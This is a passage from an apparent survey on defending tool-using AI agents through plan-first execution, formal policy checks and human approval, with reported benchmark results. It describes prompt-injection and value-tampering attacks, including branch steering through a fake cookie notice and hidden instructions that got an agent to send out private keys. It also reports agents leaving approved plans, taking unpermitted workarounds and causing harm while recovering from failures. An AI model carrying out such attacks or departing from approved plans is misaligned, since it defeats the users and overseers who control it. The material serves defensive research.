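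CaMeL also makes the models process more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. (Tokens are short pieces of text, and providers measure and charge for a model's work by the token.) Foerster and colleagues measured a smaller increase, 1.88 times, for computer use. They also tried Fides, a related system that calls the planner again after every step but hides the tool results from it. Fides completed about as many tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because the planner had to reread the whole history each time.

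### SPA

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, replace CaMeL's Python with a much smaller language, so that software can check the whole plan before it runs. SPA works as follows:

1. The planner, which SPA calls once per request, writes a plan from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model interpret some text, show something to the user, branch, or loop.
2. A program checks that the plan is well formed, for example that no step uses a value before another step has produced it.
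3. A second check gives every value a label for how confidential it is and another for how far the system can trust it. It rejects the plan if any tool would receive data that is too confidential or not trustworthy enough for it.
4. An interpreter runs the accepted plan exactly as written. If a tool fails or returns data in an unexpected form, the run ends.

SPA never asks the planner to repair a rejected plan. Otherwise, the planner could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

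The small language limits what a plan can express. In SPA, the refund plan could compare the total with 100 dollars, but the language has no arithmetic for adding up several refunds. A loop runs once for each item in a list, and the language has no direct way to limit the loop to ten items. Someone who can lengthen the list can therefore increase the number of calls without changing the plan.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. The check on data flows reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, and the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.4% to zero. The check rejected about half of all runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input.

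The check stopped four attacks out of 949, all on the same banking task, and lowered the task completion rate by 24 percentage points. This result probably understates the check's value, because the attacks in AgentDojo are mainly hidden instructions, which a fixed plan already resists, while the check is meant for attacks that tamper with values. The results also compare versions of SPA only with each other, not with a step-by-step agent using the same model, so they show how the check affects task completion but not how planning first affects it.

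SPA has an optional mode that protects against altered tool descriptions. A model infers the tools a task would need from the request alone, and the planner writes a plan using these imagined tools. SPA tries to match them to real ones. About three quarters of these runs failed at the matching stage. Even without the data-flow check, SPA completed only 14.1% of tasks in this mode.

### What corrupted values can still do

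A plan can be correct in every step and still serve an attacker. Girrens and Wang describe an invoice in which an attacker has replaced the supplier's bank account with their own. The plan to read and pay the invoice is what the user wanted, but carrying it out sends the money to the attacker. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a plan to summarise a company report from the web and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't change the recipient but can put a fraudulent link in the message.

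An attacker can also use false values to control which branch of a plan runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Many of their computer-use plans contain a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. They placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker chose, without departing from its approved plan. They then tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model confirm what was on the screen. These checks stopped some versions of the attack but not all, and stricter settings also blocked legitimate clicks.

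The refund plan either issues a refund or asks for the parcel to be returned, depending on the order's status. Anyone who can change that status from "shipped" to "pending" can keep the goods and get the money back. An approver should therefore consider whether each branch would be acceptable if it ran at the wrong time. Limits on amounts help because they apply whichever branch runs.

Values can also be wrong without any attack. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The requesting agent was following a program written before the reply arrived, so it sometimes continued without noticing the substitution.

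### Planned and step-by-step agents compared

For some kinds of work, a full plan is mostly guesswork. When a program fails a test, the error message determines which file to open, and the file's contents determine what to change. The plan "find the cause, fix it, run the tests again" tells an approver almost nothing, but to be more specific, the agent would have to guess the cause. Open-ended research has the same problem because the agent chooses each source based on what it has already read. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends working step by step for exploratory tasks and unfamiliar environments, and planning first for well-defined tasks with known tools.

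The experimental evidence is mixed, largely because researchers have chosen very different tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require any planning during the run, so AgentDojo is an easy test for systems that plan first. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 longer tasks in which the agent always has to adapt to what it finds, for example when a checkout page tells it to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an unprotected agent. The results don't show how common such work is, because the benchmark includes no other kind.

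Foerster and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working step by step, had solved 109 of their automatically scored computer tasks. When it had to follow a plan written in advance, it solved 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts. The comparison favours the step-by-step agent because it includes only tasks that agent had already solved. But the figure of 62 assumes that someone can tell which of the five attempts worked, and retrying doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent money.

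*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found that planning first worked better than acting one step at a time. The researchers wrote 50 puzzle-like tasks, ten of them impossible, and used software to check whether every action was legal and whether the goal was reached. The best set-up that wrote a complete plan solved 78% of the solvable tasks, while the agents that acted one step at a time solved at most 40%. These tasks suit planning because the description contains every relevant fact and each action always has the same effect. The models also recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks, so an approver can't assume that an agent will report when no workable plan exists.

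*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) studied web tasks that no agent had solved without a plan. Agents given a plan solved some of them, and the paper attributes every success to planning. This slightly overstates the effect, because results vary from run to run and another attempt without a plan might also have solved a few.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that their step-by-step agents did not need to do worse than agents that plan first. With enough calls, a step-by-step agent can match any of them by reading the full task description, working out a complete plan and then carrying it out. The agents in the experiment mostly acted without checking the current state, and illegal actions ended most of their failed runs. At least for tasks like these, much of the benefit of planning first seems to come from thinking the task through before acting. An agent can do that privately,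 without submitting the plan to anyone or being bound by it when a result differs from what it expected.

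## Checking a plan against rules and holding the agent to it

A branching plan can have more paths than a person could read, but a program can check them all. Soteria (He et al.) is designed to do this before the first call runs, then check each call again as the agent makes it.

### Writing the rules as formulas

Someone first has to turn the company's policy into formulas. A tool contract covers a single call and has a precondition, which the inputs must meet, and a postcondition, which the result will meet. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and return a confirmation number.

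A policy rule covers the sequence of calls. The airline's rule about flown flights is

∀*c*: Cancel. ∃*c′*: NoFlown. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c′*.result = true.

In words, every call *c* that cancels a reservation must come after a call *c′* that checked the same reservation and confirmed that none of its flights had been flown. The sign ≺ means "happened before".

A rule can also restrict where a value comes from. One such rule requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. The flat version of the shop's refund plan would fail a rule like this because the agent took the 80 dollars from the customer's message, but the version with a placeholder would pass.

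In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and rules from the policy document, and a person then checks them against the policy clause by clause, correcting mistakes and adding what is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of the three task sets they tested, and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

A formula can be weaker than the sentence it is meant to express. The airline compensates passengers 100 dollars each for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. The formula printed for this rule accepts either amount, and another rule requires only that the agent has looked up a flight and found it cancelled or delayed. An agent could pay the higher rate for a delay without violating the formula or the other rule.

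### Proving a plan before it runs

A Soteria plan consists of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and may have a guard, which is a condition for taking it. He and colleagues use this faulty cancellation plan as their example:

```
LOOKUP       read the reservation              -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE    work out hours since booking      -> CHECK_RULES
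CHECK_RULES  if hours <= 24                    -> DO_CANCEL
             otherwise                         -> NOT_PERMITTED (stop)
DO_CANCEL    cancel the reservation            -> DONE (finish)
```

The verifier goes through the states in order and works out what must be true at each one. At DO_CANCEL, for instance, the booking must be at most 24 hours old. Let Σ(*s*) stand for everything established at state *s*. Soteria then uses Dafny, a program that proves logical statements about code, to check three properties:

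- Every call meets its precondition. If a call has precondition *P* and its transition has guard *g*, then Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* must imply *P*.
- The plan cannot get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at a branch with guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, Σ(*s*) must imply *g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ. If the plan above tested for "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave it with nowhere to go.
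- Every path obeys the policy rules. The verifier keeps a record of the calls that each path would make, with their inputs and results, and tests the rules at the end of the path.

Soteria rejects the cancellation plan because, when the plan reaches DONE, the record contains a cancellation but no flown-flight check. It then reports the failed policy rule to the planner. The corrected plan needs both the check and a branch that cancels only if the check returns true, because the check might return false.

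The planner can retry up to eight times, and each time it is told why the last plan failed. If no plan passes completely, Soteria goes ahead with the one that came closest and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove. Anyone who wants approval to keep every bad plan from starting would have to remove this fallback. Unlike SPA, Soteria also takes the risk that repeated repairs will produce a plan that satisfies the formulas but misses their purpose.

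Plans pass more often if the planner can build them from standard procedures that Soteria has already verified, such as those for cancellations and refunds. In a test on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit with these procedures and 38 of 60 without them. The median plan was also shorter with them, at 8 states instead of 11.

The proof depends on the contracts describing the tools correctly, and Soteria rejects any plan that returns to an earlier state. Larger plans are a problem for related methods too. In model checking, software explores every state that a plan could reach. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, included no studies showing that this works on realistic long tasks such as software repair, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. Asking a language model to check the plan avoids the size problem but doesn't prove that the plan is safe, because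 a model that writes an unsafe plan can also generate a justification for it.

### Checking each call as it runs

The proof applies only if the agent follows the plan, but Soteria normally leaves the agent free to choose its own calls. The agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive. Before each call, a gate adds the proposed call to the record of what has happened so far and blocks the call if it would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel before checking for flown flights, the gate reports the missing check so that the agent can make it and try again. After a call, Soteria compares the result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if they do not match.

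Some rules require the agent to do something later. In the office tasks, for example, an agent that writes a file must afterwards read it back. A gate checking the write cannot determine whether the read will follow. The verifier can require the later step on every path, and Soteria checks again at the end of the task for any required steps still outstanding.

The gate would catch the clearance-goods mistake only if a tool decided whether the policy excludes an item. If the shop has such a tool, a rule can require it to return "not excluded" before any refund. If the agent reads the policy and decides for itself, the calls look the same whether it decided correctly or not.

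### What the experiments found

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks were 50 airline and 114 shop requests from τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and a computer's command line. They compared it with four alternatives:

- an unguarded agent
- NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each call
- AgentSpec, which applies rules to calls as they happen
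- Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions during the run.

A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline: Soteria (best alternative) | Shop: Soteria (best alternative) | Toolathlon: Soteria (best alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
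| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Soteria's runs contained no violations, while the best alternative had none in 93% of tasks. Soteria's result is less informative than it looks, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the gate enforces, so a working gate will always score zero. They also corrected some wrongly written rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

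One airline run illustrates the difference between the rules and the policy. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The run received full credit on the benchmark. Although He and colleagues call the upgrade a workaround that the policy does not permit, none of their 24 printed rules forbids it. The gate would have stopped this run because the agent never checked whether any flights had already been flown, but an agent that made that check and reread the reservation after the upgrade could still have cancelled it.

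The benchmarks' own completion scores are a more independent measure because they don't depend on Soteria's rules. Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the shop tasks unguarded and 90.4% with Soteria. The unguarded agent often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a plan that specifies when to act. The models also ran at low reasoning effort where that setting existed, so more reasoning might have produced some of the same gain.

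On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 8 tasks (18.6%) with Soteria and 13 (30.2%) without it, although only 5 of those 13 were free of violations. Haiku 4.5's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3% with Soteria. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the rules matter to the user. The most common violation was writing a file without looking at the folder first or reading the file back afterwards, which may do no harm.

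Soteria's lead over the best alternative is also uncertain for the smallest model. He and colleagues repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three retries instead of eight. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. AgentSpec still averaged 4.4 violations per run of the 50 tasks.

All three guarded alternatives block calls and none rolls anything back, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether pre-approval works better than monitoring with rollback.

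#### Cost and delay

On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost $0.125 per task, compared with $0.031 for the unguarded agent. Most of the increase comes from writing a new plan every time the customer replies. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and on those the cost for Opus 4.6 fell from $0.972 to $0.431.

The delays on the airline tasks, in seconds per turn of the conversation, were:

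| Model | Planning, median | Planning, 99th percentile | Carrying out, median | Carrying out, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 | 7.95 | 0.93 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 4.67 | 0.87 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 | 7.02 | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 | 7.84 | 1.56 | 2.34 |

A customer would usually wait less than three extra seconds for a plan, but about one turn in 100 would take roughly five to eight seconds or more. The gate itself takes very little time. With GPT-5.4-mini, it cut the median step from about 2.5 seconds to about 1 by stopping bad calls that the agent would otherwise have had to recover from.

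#### Which part prevents the violations

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the 50 airline tasks.

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Standard procedures added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
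| Per-call gate added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations with each model, and the rise from 44% to 46% amounts to a single task. The gate removed all the other violations. We would expect this if the agent often ignores the plan, because the proof then does not apply to what it does. However, no set-up used the gate without a plan, so the test does not show how much the plan adds to the gate. A developer who can build only one and mainly wants to prevent violations should probably choose the gate.

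### When the agent departs from the plan

Agents often depart from a plan that is only text in their instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had each of three models write plans for web, coding and simulated household tasks, then carry out its own plans one step at a time. They counted a plan as followed if the agent performed every step in order, even with other actions in between.

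Across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents kept between 12% and 68% of their plans. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for three of the four benchmarks, but the results for individual models range more widely. The agents kept longer plans less often. On the web benchmark WebArena, Qwen3.6 kept 59% of plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten.

Departing from a plan is sometimes the right decision. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standard instructions contain a four-part plan: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and test the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the bug was easy. Without the plan in its instructions, each model fixed fewer bugs overall, but it also fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the plan.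 Some of these were due to chance. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent following the plan had written a faulty test and then kept trying to pass it.

An agent that departs from the approved plan, even for a good reason, is doing something the approver has not judged. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Reminders can make departures less likely, but they can't rule them out.

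The reliable remedy is strict execution, in which software refuses any call that the plan does not allow next. CaMeL and SPA do this by running the plan as a program. Soteria has a strict mode that accepts only fully verified plans, although He and colleagues ran their experiments in a looser mode. In their example, a customer wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. Strict mode blocks the lookup because it is not in the cancellation plan, while the looser mode allows it because it breaks no rule.

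The looser mode is a poor fit when a person has approved the plan, because the gate compares calls with the rules and not with the plan. Suppose the person approves a refund for order 4417 and the agent refunds order 4471 instead. The gate lets the refund through if the agent has made all the required checks on order 4471. A shop could allow extra read-only calls and require every other call to match the plan exactly, but it would still need to control where data from the extra reads can go.

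When Oota and colleagues used software to enforce the kind of planning that each model had chosen, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the coding tasks. These gains do not establish that strict execution makes an agent more successful, because one of the methods revises the plan after each result and another carries out several complete plans and keeps the best outcome. The latter performed best on the household tasks, but an agent that issues refunds could not use it, because every attempt would pay the customer.

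### When the world changes after approval

A plan that was correct when approved can be wrong by the time it runs. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) describe a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit from different accounts. Each request is acceptable alone, so both pass, and the team ends up spending 11. Peng and Wu call this stale authorization, or stale approval when a person's decision is out of date. The facts have much more time to change when a person takes an hour to answer than when a program answers in a second.

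Soteria's rules do not solve this problem, because the flown-flight rule requires the check to come before the cancellation but does not limit how long before. If the customer thinks for an hour between the two calls, the first flight may have left by then, and both the proof and the gate would still accept the cancellation.

Some widely used software does not check for such changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined the approval features in LangChain and in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Neither reread the approval policy or the outside state when an approved call ran. The study also analysed 17 security advisories about approved actions that had lasting effects beyond their approval. In 5 of them, the approval remained valid after a script, setting or policy had changed. In the other 12, the product did more than the approval had named, displayed or recorded,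 which could happen without any such change.

The remedy is to check the conditions again when the call runs. In the refund plan, the agent could read the order's status immediately before cancelling the shipment, but the courier could still collect the parcel between the two calls. It is safer for the agent to make a single call that tells the order system to cancel the shipment only if its status is still "pending". The system then checks and updates the record in one operation, so the record can't change in between.

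When several agents share a budget, one may spend the money while a person is still reviewing another's plan. Peng and Wu describe two ways to handle this. The system can check the budget again when the person answers, but it may then have to refuse a plan the person has just approved. Or it can reserve the money during the review, which keeps the approval valid but stops anyone else from spending that money. Their prototype, MasuGate, supports both and prevented stale authorizations that simpler designs missed. The purchasing test followed a script and used no language model, so it didn't test how agents react to a late refusal.

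EffectMatch, the system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ties each approval to the current state of the task and the version of the plan. Each approval also has an expiry date and can be used only once. If the application approves a payment on an invoice and someone then blocks the supplier, the approval no longer works. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first change happens, so a second process or a retry cannot use it again.

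Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tried three lighter remedies on 66 tasks in which something an agent has checked can change before the agent uses it. They rewrote prompts, monitored the state for changes, and combined the check and the action in one tool. Together, these reduced the share of runs with this weakness only from 12% to 8%.

Rechecking with a program takes little effort, but asking a person again after every change does not scale. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests lead people to give broad, permanent approvals, which creates the same problem of outdated permission. It makes more sense for software to recheck the facts and ask the person again only when a fact that mattered to the decision has changed.

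### When a call fails halfway

Longer plans are more likely to contain a call that fails. If we assume each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 5% of five-call plans and 18% of 20-call plans will contain a failure. Soteria's proof does not cover these failures, because it assumes that every tool does what its contract specifies whenever the inputs are valid. When a call fails, Soteria passes the error to the agent, which tries again.

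Retrying a tool call is dangerous when nobody knows whether the first attempt worked. A payment service may issue an 80-dollar refund and then lose its connection before confirming it. The agent receives an error and requests the refund again, so the customer gets 160 dollars.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents cause harm when recovering from ordinary failures. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write short programs that operate simulated apps. Such a program might add an item to a shopping cart, save an address and then fail while placing the order. The first two changes remain, but the agent sees only the error. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 failures and compared the databases before and after. In 143 cases they could confirm a partial change and judge what followed. The agent's recovery caused harm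 in 30 of these. After weighting for how they chose the sample, they estimated the rate of harm at 24.6% (95% interval 15.6–34.4%).

In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In 4 it deleted the user's data, for example by emptying a cart that had existed before the task, and in 6 it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the harm had been repaired by the end of the run. The rate may differ for current models, because more than half of the 143 cases came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, and most of the rest came from models released before 2025. Nearly all the confirmed failures came from the shopping app.

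A common protection against repeated effects is an idempotency key, an identifier that the caller attaches to an operation. If the service receives the same key twice, it returns the first result without repeating the operation. In a small test with 17 failures, Trofimov and Novikov asked the agent to supply the keys. This did not noticeably reduce harm, because the agent gave the same operation a new key when it tried again. They also calculated that keys derived by software from the content of the call would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But in 30 episodes, those keys would also have matched changes that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

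A fixed plan is a better source of keys. The runtime can combine the plan's number with the step's number, so the refund keeps the same key however often the agent retries it. In a loop, the key must also include the repetition number. This protection ends if the agent writes a new plan after the failure, unless the runtime carries over the record of completed steps.

When a service does not accept keys, the agent has to find out what happened before it tries again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a wrapper checking for the call's effect before any retry substantially reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

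Preventing duplicates still leaves the customer without a parcel or a refund if the payment service refuses the payment. The plan therefore needs an undo path, which the approver can judge along with everything else:

```
cancel_shipment(order.shipment)
result = refund(order.total, order.card)

if no result arrives: result = look_up_refund(order)

if result is "paid":      email(order.email, confirmation of order.total)
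if result is "refused":   book_delivery(order), pass to staff
otherwise:                stop, pass to staff
```

The last line matters because the lookup can fail too. Similarly, when EffectMatch cannot establish what a call did, it stops the steps that depend on that call and saves this decision so that a restarted process does not run them.

EffectMatch also covers calls that succeed but do more than the approver accepted. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an approved update marks an invoice as paid, and an automatic rule in the database adds a notification that nobody approved. If the database can hold the changes back, EffectMatch compares them with the approved outcome and cancels them all if they differ. If an unexpected effect has already left the database, as with a payment sent to another company, EffectMatch can only report the difference and halt. In tests on 206 business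 tasks, it let every correct run through and stopped every wrong result. Zhang and colleagues planted the faults themselves, so the tests do not show how it would handle faults they did not think of.

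## Asking a person to approve the plan

Rule checking works only for rules that someone has written down. A company may still want a person to approve plans that involve large sums, unusual requests or a policy that leaves room for judgement. That person did not write the plan and may have others waiting, so the approval request has to contain what they need:

- every call that changes something or sends something out, in order
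- the exact target of each call, such as the order number, the card or the email address
- the effects that nobody can undo, and what it would take to offset the others
- the values that are still unknown, and where they will come from
- the limit on each unknown value, and what the agent does if a value exceeds it.

For the refund task, a poor request would be:

> The agent will resolve the customer's refund request for order 4417 in line with company policy. Approve?

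This leaves out the amount, the cancelled shipment and the email, and "in line with company policy" is only the agent's own claim. A better request would be:

```
Customer's request: cancel order 4417 and refund the money

If the order has not shipped, the agent will
  1. cancel the shipment
     to offset: book a new delivery, if the item is still in stock
  2. refund the order total to the card used for the order
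     to offset: charge the card again, which may fail
  3. email a confirmation to the address on the order
     cannot be undone
If it has shipped, the agent will only email return instructions
     cannot be undone

Not known yet
  Order total: comes from the order record; above 100 dollars, stop
  Whether the policy allows a refund: the agent decides by reading
     the policy, and nothing else checks its decision

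If the refund is refused: book a new delivery, pass to staff
```

The entry about the policy shows the approver where the clearance-goods mistake could happen. The approver can't rule it out in advance, but can refuse the plan until a separate check is in place or ask to see the order first.

Software should fill in the approval request from the plan that will actually run, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe it wrongly. The request should describe effects as well as commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 31 of them the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge. One example is the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

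*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

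| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

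Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The single statement may have reduced unsafe approvals further. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranged from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The statement also depends on software finding the problem first. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

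### How well people judge plans

The experiment above tested requests for single actions, while *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whole plans. In that study, 248 people supervised an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so the results are better evidence of how people judge plans than of how well agents write them.

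Three of the six original plans had faults, all for the three tasks that people had rated as riskier. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 81% and 97% trusted each correct plan, but only 3% to 21% distrusted each faulty one. Some of the trust in faulty plans was reasonable, because they could still work. For example, the agent paid a credit card bill correctly in 78% of its unsupervised runs despite a flaw in the plan.

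The currency task is a clearer case. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The task failed whenever nobody edited the plan, yet only 11% of people in one group and 20% in the other distrusted it. To notice the fault, they had to remember from a tutorial that each step could contain only one action.

Editing plans had mixed results. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged correct plans. Among those who did not check individual actions, success on the alarm task fell from 95% without editing to 75% with it. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, with no significant difference. Allowing approvers only to accept or refuse a plan would prevent them from damaging it, but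 would also stop them from fixing its errors.

On the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. An approver who saw only the plan could not have caught this error. Letting people correct individual actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler task, in which 30 people accepted or rejected plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Half of the language model's plans were correct. People judged 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly on average, and 1.76 when they also received an explanation. The improvement does not show that explanations help people reason about a plan, because each explanation, which they read before deciding, also stated whether the plan was right. The result without explanations is more useful, because it shows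 that people misjudged about a quarter of the plans even in a puzzle where they had all the relevant facts.

### Joint planning in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines plan approval with checks on individual actions (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). The agent writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can edit the steps, ask for changes or accept the plan, and nothing runs until they accept. If the agent later needs a new plan, it has to ask for approval again.

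A second check, called the action guard, covers what the agent does after the user approves the plan. Developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is needed.

The main numerical test of Magentic-UI used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with a language model simulating the user. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task. A knowledgeable user can therefore help a lot, but the test doesn't isolate the value of reviewing the plan, because the simulated user also helped during the task and supplied the final answer to 18% of the questions. The extra information also included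 a plan written by a person, which a real user would seldom have.

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Participants often edited plans to add personal preferences, and many changed their minds once the agent was working. They wanted to approve payments, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Some also found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting a change. One participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

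In a security test, none of 24 attack scenarios succeeded against the default set-up. When the researchers turned the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to send out private keys. The protections included isolated software containers and a browser without the user's passwords, so the test does not show how many attacks the approvals alone would have stopped.

The plans in Magentic-UI are also less specific than the refund plan. They have no branches, and the agent may do more within a step than its description suggests. In most of the benchmark tests, the median plan had two steps. Mozannar and colleagues warn that longer plans may take too much effort to edit.

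### What acceptance rates show

Developers worry that people who see many approval prompts will stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic consider it a core weakness of approving each action.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These figures alone do not show that users are careless, because most prompts are probably for safe commands. If 3 in every 100 prompts deserved a refusal (an assumed figure), a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who refused 3 in every 100 at random would also approve 97%, but would almost always miss the dangerous ones.

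The rate also covers only the prompts that people still see. About half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Experienced users may be supervising in other ways. The *Singapore Consensus* cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a developer may reject a safe plan because they want a different design, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

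Measuring how often reviewers catch faulty requests requires planting some and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this with single approval prompts in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

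The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to support replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a model judges calls in place of the user. Anthropic introduced the feature in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, but it missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

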